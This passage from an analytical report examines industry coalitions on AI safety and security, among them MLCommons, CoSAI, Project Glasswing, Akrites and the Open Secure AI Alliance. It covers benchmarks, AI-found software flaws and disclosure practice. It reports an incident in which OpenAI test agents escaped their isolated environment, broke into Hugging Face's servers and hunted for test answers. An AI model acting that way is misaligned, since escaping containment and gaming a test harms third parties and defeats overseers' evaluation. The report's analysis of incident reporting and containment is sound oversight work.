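MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it designs its tests in the open, and that companies have "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'". The last point is optimistic, because a company that can advertise a better grade has a good short-term reason to want one.

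The hidden prompts are a better safeguard. A developer cannot train its chatbot on questions it has never seen, and it does not know which models will judge the answers. However, MLCommons often has to test a closed chatbot over the internet, so the prompts pass through the developer's servers. MLCommons asks companies not to record or train on the prompts, but it would have difficulty proving that a company had done so.

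The rules on publicity also help. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to advertise only official grades and require it to state the exact product, language and version of the test. The product on sale must have the same safety features as the one MLCommons tested, and a company that breaks the rules can face a permanent ban. The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results. This stops companies from advertising practice scores, but it also discourages independent researchers from checking the official ones.

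The most serious weakness of the MLCommons test is that companies can keep their products out of the published results. The results page lists three systems that qualified for testing but have no published grades: xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Each company had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA did this even though it had helped to pay for the test and supplied its lead author. There may be an innocent explanation, but companies that expect poor grades have the most to gain from staying out, so the published results probably make the industry look safer than it is. MLCommons deserves some credit for naming the missing systems.

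The jailbreak benchmark has a stricter rule. Developers got 14 days' notice, and MLCommons would have withheld a model's name only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, but no licence did. The benchmark's results show no obvious favouritism either. Two of the three models that did better under attack came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither of which helped pay for the first version of AILuminate.

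Outside members are a weaker check than hidden prompts. Academics can vote, and critics can join the working group, but they need time and technical knowledge to influence it. But MLCommons has been fairly open about its own failings. The AILuminate paper includes a long list of ways a benchmark can mislead people and shows which precautions MLCommons had and had not taken. McGregor, who had worked on AILuminate, then turned this kind of list into a method for judging other benchmarks.

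### The Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI began on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, as a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal were its founding Premier Sponsors, the most expensive sponsorship tier. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz joined as ordinary sponsors.

J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic were the first leaders of CoSAI's technical steering committee, so a company can lead the technical work without buying the most expensive sponsorship.

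CoSAI started with three workstreams. The first dealt with the software supply chain, which for AI includes the models and training data a company gets from others. A bank that downloads a model, for instance, needs a way to check who made it and whether anyone has tampered with it since. The second helped security teams prepare for attacks that use AI or target it. The third worked on governance, meaning how an organisation assesses the security risks of its AI and decides who is responsible for them.

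Several founders already had frameworks for much of this. Google had published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023, and IBM had a framework for securing generative AI by January 2024. It is reasonable to ask why the industry needed more documents from the same companies.

The founders replied that having so many frameworks was the problem. CoSAI's charter describes a "patchwork of guidelines and standards" that are often inconsistent. Google's David LaBianca, who co-chaired CoSAI's governing board, told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the coalition came from the need to democratise knowledge about using AI securely. Google also had a practical reason to work with others, because its customers often use models and cloud services from several companies and can apply a shared method to all of them more easily than Google's own. Rivals are also more likely to adopt a document they helped to write.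 Google would benefit if the shared version resembled its own, which is a common motive for joining a standards body.

By its first anniversary, CoSAI had published a paper on preparing defenders and a set of principles for AI agents, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*. Under the principles, agents should remain accountable to people, work within set limits and leave a record that others can check. Few companies would object to these principles, but deciding how tight the limits should be for a particular agent is difficult.

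CoSAI has also grown, from more than 30 partner organisations in September 2024 to more than 40 in February 2026. Meta joined that month (*Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, 2026), so all six members of the Frontier Model Forum have now sponsored CoSAI at some point. The announcement listed ten Premier Sponsors, which would pay a total of $700,000 a year at list price. Intel, a founder, was no longer one of them.

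AI security guidance is still fragmented. In April 2026, CoSAI, NIST and five other bodies formed MOSAIC to coordinate it, in response to complaints that someone consulting ten respected organisations could find ten definitions of "AI risk". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said in GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) that defenders had been complaining for two years that conflicting advice slowed them down. CoSAI had existed for most of that time. MOSAIC's first tasks include agreeing on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, and its founders do not intend to write another framework.

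### Why this work is easier to agree on, and who uses it

Companies can approve a test or a guide without giving anything up. A developer can still sell a chatbot that MLCommons's test rates Poor, and a CoSAI sponsor can ignore the coalition's principles for agents when it builds its own agents. A limit on conduct, such as a promise to delay a dangerous model, could make a company forgo a product launch while its rivals went ahead with theirs.

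Technical questions are also easier to settle with evidence. If two engineers disagree about whether a digital signature would reveal a tampered model, they can test it. No experiment could have settled the Partnership on AI's argument over facial recognition, because the two sides wanted different things. CoSAI avoids many such arguments by excluding subjects like bias and misinformation. AILuminate covers hate and defamation, which are more contentious, but nobody has to act on the results.

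Companies also benefit commercially from shared technical work. A common test can replace dozens of questionnaires from worried customers, and security firms can sell products that follow a common guide. Companies will therefore probably keep paying for the work even if public concern about AI fades. These benefits also give members less reason to write a test that would embarrass most of them.

There is some evidence that people use AILuminate. Stanford's researchers relied on it for their annual survey of AI, and MLCommons has contributed to an international standard on AI testing through the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Developers can also run the practice tests privately while training a model. This may be the benchmark's most valuable use, but outsiders cannot see how many developers do it or what they fix. It is harder to find evidence that a customer has rejected a chatbot, or that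 a developer has delayed one, because of its grade.

CoSAI's influence is even harder to trace. Anyone can reuse its documents without telling it, so even a widely used guide might leave little evidence of its use. CoSAI is one of MOSAIC's founders, which shows that other standards bodies take it seriously. To show that its advice works, CoSAI would need to check whether organisations that followed it suffered fewer successful attacks than similar ones that did not.

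## Project Glasswing and Akrites, coalitions to repair software flaws that AI can find

Almost every company runs open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse for free. The news site FOSS Force cites an estimate that 96% of codebases include it. Small teams of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after this software. AI models now find security flaws in it faster than the maintainers can repair them, and in 2026 two coalitions formed to deal with the problem. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives organisations it has chosen access to models that are very good at finding flaws. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, coordinates the repairs.

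### How people report a flaw

Under the usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch before publishing the details. By convention the finder waits 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users can install it. The maintainers may also warn some large users and suppliers under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date.

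Participants label information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). TLP:RED is for named recipients only, TLP:AMBER for an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, TLP:GREEN for a trusted community, and TLP:CLEAR for anyone. The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, so the system works only if everyone respects them.

AI makes this procedure harder both before and after a patch is released. Finding a serious flaw in a major project used to take an expert weeks and now takes a model minutes, according to *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites' founders. Several companies may scan the same library and each send the maintainers a differently worded report of the same flaw. Once the patch is out, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the changed code and build an attack, sometimes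 within hours, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the patch in more danger than before.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Among other things, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

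According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. OpenAI was not on the list, and the independent developer Simon Willison wrote that he would have liked to see it there.

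Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to two Linux Foundation projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

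The partners had few obligations in return. They were to use the model for defence and share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic decides who joins Glasswing, supplies the model that members share, sets the model's price and can change the terms. The published terms mention no membership fee, board or vote, so Glasswing is not a consortium in the strict sense. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly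 got access. In October Anthropic announced that it would move all members into one tier of its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer restrictions.

The arrangement was quick. About 50 organisations had access to the model at or soon after launch, whereas the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to sign an agreement on sharing warnings. Tightly controlling who could join also made sense, because the model would have been just as useful to criminals.

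But it left a private company to decide whose software got protection first. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since free credits introduce large organisations to a product they may later pay for, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. Members depend on a single supplier. The US government's order in June to suspend Claude Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, a newer model in the same series as Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's members could not have restored it by voting. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be a better home for this kind of work.

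### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

The first results came out on 22 May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

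Anthropic had meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Here the repairs went much more slowly.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
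| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked flaws | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. Some maintainers asked for the raw findings without these checks. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

In one success, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so that a fake bank site looked legitimate to the user's browser. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

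Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The share falls to 5.5% if it includes another 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. The share patched has probably risen since, because most of the 90-day periods had not yet run out. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

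Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that used a weaker Anthropic model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign paid staff instead of waiting for volunteers. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help open-source developers repair flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude. Claude can draft a patch, but someone who knows the project still has to judge whether the patch will break anything.

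### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to supply some of that missing labour. Its founders were:

- the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI;
- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft (with its subsidiary GitHub), NVIDIA and Red Hat;
- the security and software-supply firms Chainguard, Endor Labs, RapidFort, Sonatype and Zscaler;
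- the banks Citi and JPMorganChase;
- the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone;
- the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Rust programming language.

Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum are therefore in Akrites, all except Meta.

Akrites has a shared security incident response team, which gives maintainers one group to deal with instead of dozens. The team checks each report and merges it with any duplicates. It then assigns people to the case, works on a fix with the maintainers, contacts affected organisations and prepares a public advisory. Every case follows the same disclosure process. Each report starts at TLP:RED, so only the people assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. The founders call confidentiality "non-negotiable" because attackers could use an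 undisclosed flaw in a popular package as a weapon.

Akrites sends its fixes back to the original project, where the maintainers decide what to do with them. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself. This worried some developers, one of whom wrote on a security mailing list that he had heard Akrites would take over projects that did not fix flaws fast enough. David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the rule applied only where there was no active maintainer. This protects active maintainers from a takeover, but it also means Akrites cannot overrule them if they leave a dangerous flaw open.

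The seed money comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security work on important open-source projects. Members pay fees according to their tier (Associate, General or Premier), and each must lend between one and ten engineers (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). The engineers may well matter more than the fees, since maintainers lack skilled labour. When the Rust Foundation joined, its head, Rebecca Rumbul, said that security response had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long.

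Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. His team was adapting an existing system from Carnegie Mellon University and adding AI tools to spot duplicates and draft patches. He expected the system to start taking automated reports in September and planned to let anyone reuse the software. Akrites does not appear to have published a count of patches since then, so it is too early to say whether the coalition has made repairs faster.

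### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A case from October 2026 shows where the delays arise. PHP is a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The foundation that looks after it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

An outside audit found one of two related flaws in PHP in 2024. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its clean-up code and may leave a piece of data half built. The clean-up code treats that data as complete, which lets an attacker who sends the right web request run commands on the server. Nobody knew in 2024 that the flaw could be used this way. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how PHP's security team, which decides by consensus, kept stalling because every possible fix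 risked breaking something else.

In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws with the help of an AI model. They were working through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models. Krazit (2026) recounts in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that OpenAI and Wiz, a Google-owned security firm, confirmed the findings. Everyone involved then agreed not to disclose the flaws until the PHP team released its patches at 2pm GMT on 21 October.

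The flaws stayed secret for about two months. On 17 October somebody tried to exploit them on a decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them. On 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some of the details, and Dutch, French and other public bodies took their websites offline. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the patches came out and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after.

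Many servers remained unpatched after the patches were released. At the time, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. Owners of small websites often had to wait for their hosting company, and version numbers were unreliable, so many administrators could not tell whether their servers were safe. Even so, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins after three weeks, probably because the flaws are hard to exploit on a real server.

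Akrites does not seem to have handled this case. It could have lent engineers to the PHP team, which might have helped after the 2024 audit. But the team was active, so the last-resort rule would not have applied, and Akrites could not have settled the argument over which fix to choose. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation has since asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security.

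### Why rivals joined the same body

The founders of Akrites disagree on many issues, including whether developers should release powerful models openly. Several also have their own repair programmes. Anthropic has Glasswing, OpenAI has Patch the Planet, IBM and Red Hat have a joint programme, and Chainguard leads another coalition.

But Akrites, like MLCommons and CoSAI, limits itself to technical work that requires little of its members, who only have to agree that a flaw in a shared library needs fixing.

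The members also all use the software. A patch to an encryption library protects Citi and JPMorganChase equally, and neither loses a customer to the other by helping to write it. Outsiders can use the patch without contributing, at no extra cost to the members.

Companies can do harm by searching for flaws separately. If ten companies scan the same library and find the same flaw, the maintainers get ten reports to read, and any of the ten companies might leak the flaw. Each member therefore benefits when a rival joins and sends its reports through the same team. This is a stronger reason to cooperate than most safety consortia can offer.

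Members can also count repairs, which makes it easier to justify the cost to their managers and to notice if the work is failing. The founders of Akrites promise to judge themselves by how many systems have installed a patch. This is a much better measure than the number of patches released, but it is much harder to obtain because nobody has a list of everyone who runs a given library.

Some members also have a commercial interest in the work. Chainguard, Endor Labs, RapidFort and Sonatype sell products that help companies use open-source code safely, and AI developers sell the models that find the flaws. The head of Endor Labs said at the launch that fewer than 5% of recently validated flaws had patches, a problem that creates demand for his company's products. His figure was probably not much of an exaggeration, since it is close to the 5.5% calculated from Anthropic's numbers.

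### Who finds out first

Any system of advance warning gives some people an advantage. In 2014 a few companies got early notice of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. They then advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux distributions were unprepared.

Something similar may have happened with PHP. Chainguard, a founder of Akrites, allegedly published software containing the fixes a few hours before the embargo ended, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. This would have protected Chainguard's customers, but it could also have shown attackers what to look for. Akamai, a security company, complained more generally in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* about firms that use early access as "a marketing asset" while everyone without it stays exposed. Akamai competes with some of these firms, but its complaint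 is reasonable.

Glasswing gave its members a longer head start, because they could search their own systems for months with a model that smaller companies could not use. Anthropic argues that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release, and that billions of people who use the members' software benefit from the repairs without being members themselves. It also expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, which left little time for a head start. The argument is convincing for a browser or an operating system, whose users all get the update, but less so for a bank that uses the model to protect only itself.

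The Japanese outlet ITmedia reports that Akrites intends to get patches installed at operators of critical infrastructure before it publishes an advisory. The founders defend this by arguing that attackers can now exploit a published patch so quickly that power grids and hospitals cannot safely wait for publication. They also argue that the number of people who know about a flaw must stay small, because each additional person makes a leak more likely.

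Both arguments are sound, but they conflict, because every operator that gets a patch early is another place it could leak from. Neither settles which operators count as critical. Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone could expect early patches either because they pay for Akrites or because millions of people depend on their infrastructure. A small hospital that has never heard of Akrites could expect them only because people depend on it. Akrites could address much of the concern by publishing its criteria for early notice and making clear that paying for a higher tier does not get a company earlier notice.

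Engineers lent by members pose a harder problem. Under TLP:RED, a bank's engineer who works on a case is not allowed to tell the bank about the flaw. But the engineer may know that the bank runs the affected software, and if the bank suddenly switched off one of its servers, it would be difficult to prove that this was a coincidence.

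## The Open Secure AI Alliance, a large coalition without the leading closed developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest websites for sharing open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and alter). Eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the chip maker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. More than 120 organisations had joined by 4 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not joined, although all three support Akrites.

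### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. It ran them in an isolated test environment, but they found a way onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it. Its investigators wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, which were available to them only over the internet. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese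 developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company. Fortune (2026) observed that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

Supporters of open models then overstated the models' role in the response. The alliance's launch statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security*, credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) went further, claiming that Hugging Face could fix the problem only because it had open models. Hugging Face's own, narrower account describes GLM-5.2 analysing the log and separately lists repairs such as closing the flaws and rebuilding the affected machines. The company also wrote that its experience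 was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", meaning models that customers use over the internet.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. But a defender needs that approval before an attack and still has to send its data to another company. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own computers, which makes sense even if commercial models get better at recognising defenders.

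### From 27 founders to more than 120

The launch came in the middle of a political argument. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a wide ban on Chinese open models, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that The Stack describes as close to the frontier. That month NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. It had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

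Reports differed on how many founders the alliance had. The Linux Foundation named 37 on launch day. Engadget counted 27, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported at least 35. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, wrote "nearly 40", and Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* put the number above 40. The counts probably differed because companies were still joining while reporters were writing.

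NVIDIA then added later members to its launch statement, which now lists 122 names and calls them all "inaugural partners". Amazon and Visa, for example, joined on 4 August, the day SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported the new total. The number of independent organisations is somewhat smaller, because the list counts GitHub separately from its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat separately from IBM.

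In October, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting for approval to join the alliance.

### What members contribute

Much of the alliance's work concerns the software around a model. An AI agent needs a harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent also needs an identity, limits on what it may do, and a record of what it has done. A company can use these to control an agent, whichever model the agent uses.

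NVIDIA described some of the contributions at the launch and many more a week later in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The examples below show how much of the work was new.

| Member | Contribution | State when the member offered it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace | Released at the launch |
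| HPE | SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a system verify the identity of an agent or service | Already existed |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors, a file format for models that cannot hide a program that runs when someone opens the file | Already existed |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell, which supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software | Already existed |
| Microsoft | MDASH, a set of AI agents that look for software flaws and debate whether they are real | Already existed |
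| Uber | Parts of ADR, which reconstructs what an agent did and why | Already running on 30,000 of Uber's devices |
| Mistral | Shieldstral, a model that detects unsafe content | Released on 4 August |
| SpaceXAI | The weights of its Grok models | Promised for later |

So a company could join by listing something it already gave away. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced that GitLab had joined in October, described membership as an extension of the company's existing work. Bringing these tools together may still help defenders who did not know about them or who need them to work together. But a long list is poor evidence that the alliance has caused members to build anything.

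Model Risk Bench, released on 1 December, is better evidence. NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and other members, including Cisco and Hugging Face. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, it combines definitions of risk, tests, and extra training that developers can use to correct the weaknesses they find. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the definitions into its safety index. The index tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything, as it could on MLCommons' AILuminate test. Such an index could also show which models refuse to help honest defenders. However, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench at its own conference and might have made something similar with Microsoft alone.

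### How SAFE would work

The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of incidents involving AI agents and turn them into advice for everyone. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened to public comment on 4 August.

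A member would have to report whenever its AI system got into someone else's system without permission or exposed confidential information. It would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), so a company would have to report an event even if it had believed the target was a simulation.

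The deadlines, including one for customers that Cybersecurity Dive describes, are as follows:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if their data has probably leaked.
- It sends SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent this.
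- It reports on its repairs within 90 days.

Suppose a software company tests an agent on what it believes is a simulated network. A configuration error lets the agent reach a supplier's real server, and it copies a file of passwords. The company warns the supplier and reports to SAFE. It keeps the prompts, the agent's steps and permissions, and the versions of the model and safeguards.

SAFE's reviewers then examine the whole system, including whether a cloud provider or other partner undermined a safeguard that the company relied on. If they find the same mistake in several reports, they can recommend a control that would have stopped it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* lists several such controls from the draft, such as blocking all outgoing connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what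 it may do. SAFE could also publish a test that other companies run on their own networks, without revealing who had the original accident.

These duties go further than the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which lets each member decide what to disclose. But SAFE is meant to encourage learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement", so it is unclear what would happen to a member that hid an incident.

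They modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses. Pilots have a strong reason to report, because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. SAFE offers companies no such protection. A company's report could help a customer sue it, so its lawyers will probably advise it to disclose as little as possible. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But supporting sharing in principle is easy, and companies have not yet had to disclose anything embarrassing.

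SAFE is not yet operating. In December 2026, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments.

### The move to the Linux Foundation

On 2 September, five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that NVIDIA stepped back so that no single company would steer it. The Linux Foundation now hosts the alliance and decides which applicants to admit. Weatherford said there were companies and countries "that you may not want to be part of this", but he did not give the criteria.

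It is less clear who decides everything else. The alliance's website invites companies, researchers and governments to join but gives no charter, fees or voting rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether NVIDIA has a guaranteed board seat or whether members who pay more have more influence. Outsiders cannot infer the answers from the Linux Foundation's name, because some of the consortia it hosts, such as the Confidential Computing Consortium, guarantee a board seat only to top-tier members.

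The move did make the alliance less dependent on one company's leaders. Huang, the industry's best-known advocate of open models, resigned from NVIDIA in November, and developers worried that his successor might change the company's strategy. NVIDIA reinstated him within weeks. If he had not returned, the alliance would still have had a host, but NVIDIA might have supported it less generously.

But NVIDIA was also gaining influence through an acquisition. On 3 September, the day after the handover, it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website holds over 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use it.

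The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. NVIDIA expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The deal would combine two of the five companies that led the drafting of SAFE. A break-in at one of them, Hugging Face, prompted the alliance.

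### Why NVIDIA and its partners want open models

Defenders have good reasons to want tools they can inspect. A bank can check what an open tool does with its data, adapt it to its own network, and keep using it if the supplier goes out of business. In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, said that open development also lets independent researchers find blind spots in one another's work. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, pointed out, however, that attackers sometimes slip malicious code into open-source projects. He expects more developers to sign their code so that users can detect tampering.

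NVIDIA also has a commercial reason. If a hospital pays Google for a closed AI model, the model may run on chips that Google designed itself. If the hospital downloads an open model instead, it has to buy or rent its own computing power, and NVIDIA sells more AI chips than anyone else. Open models also let more companies build AI products, so NVIDIA depends less on a few very large customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* says that if these models succeed, they would keep NVIDIA's hardware and CUDA, its programming software, central to the industry.

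NVIDIA has put a lot of money behind this strategy, including a $6 billion deal in August with Poolside, a start-up that makes AI for programmers. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore doesn't need open models to beat closed ones, as long as plenty of companies keep buying its chips.

The third motive is to influence the law, and NVIDIA has been frank about it. Weatherford told Tech.eu that officials and legislators were discussing new rules for open and closed models, and that NVIDIA was "trying to get in front of this conversation". In its launch statement, NVIDIA asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Linux Foundation added that they should not confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might draw that line differently, since they reportedly use the Frontier Model Forum to catch Chinese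 competitors distilling their models.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of self-regulation predicts that companies will do less once the threat of a law recedes. If Washington drops the idea of a ban and members still finish SAFE, that will be good evidence that they wanted it for its own sake.

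### The case against open weights

A developer that finds criminals using its closed model can suspend their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back an open model they have downloaded. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that once a model runs on someone's own machine, its safety controls are "just another layer of software" that the owner can remove. The Linux Foundation accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace.

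Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not join because he was concerned that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack. The publication also reported that he wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models, open or closed.

NVIDIA replies in its launch statement that people can misuse closed models too, and that secrecy does not stop determined attackers. Red Hat points out that proprietary models caused the trouble at Hugging Face, while an open one helped resolve it. This is true, but OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals for the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous closed models are with their safeguards on, and any user can remove the safeguards from an open model. It does provide strong evidence that developers need to contain their experiments better.

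Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start, but when a developer releases the weights of an equally capable model, attackers get it on the same day as defenders. Defenders then have to patch every system, because attackers need to find only one that is unpatched. But an open release also reaches the small companies that Glasswing left out.

The argument for openness is therefore strongest for models like GLM-5.2, which people around the world have already downloaded. A US ban would take a useful tool away from law-abiding defenders, while criminals would keep their copies. The argument is weakest for a new model that is much better at hacking than anything attackers already have. The alliance's founders oppose "blanket restrictions" on open models. They could still support narrower ones, but their launch statement does not identify any they would accept.

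### Rival coalitions

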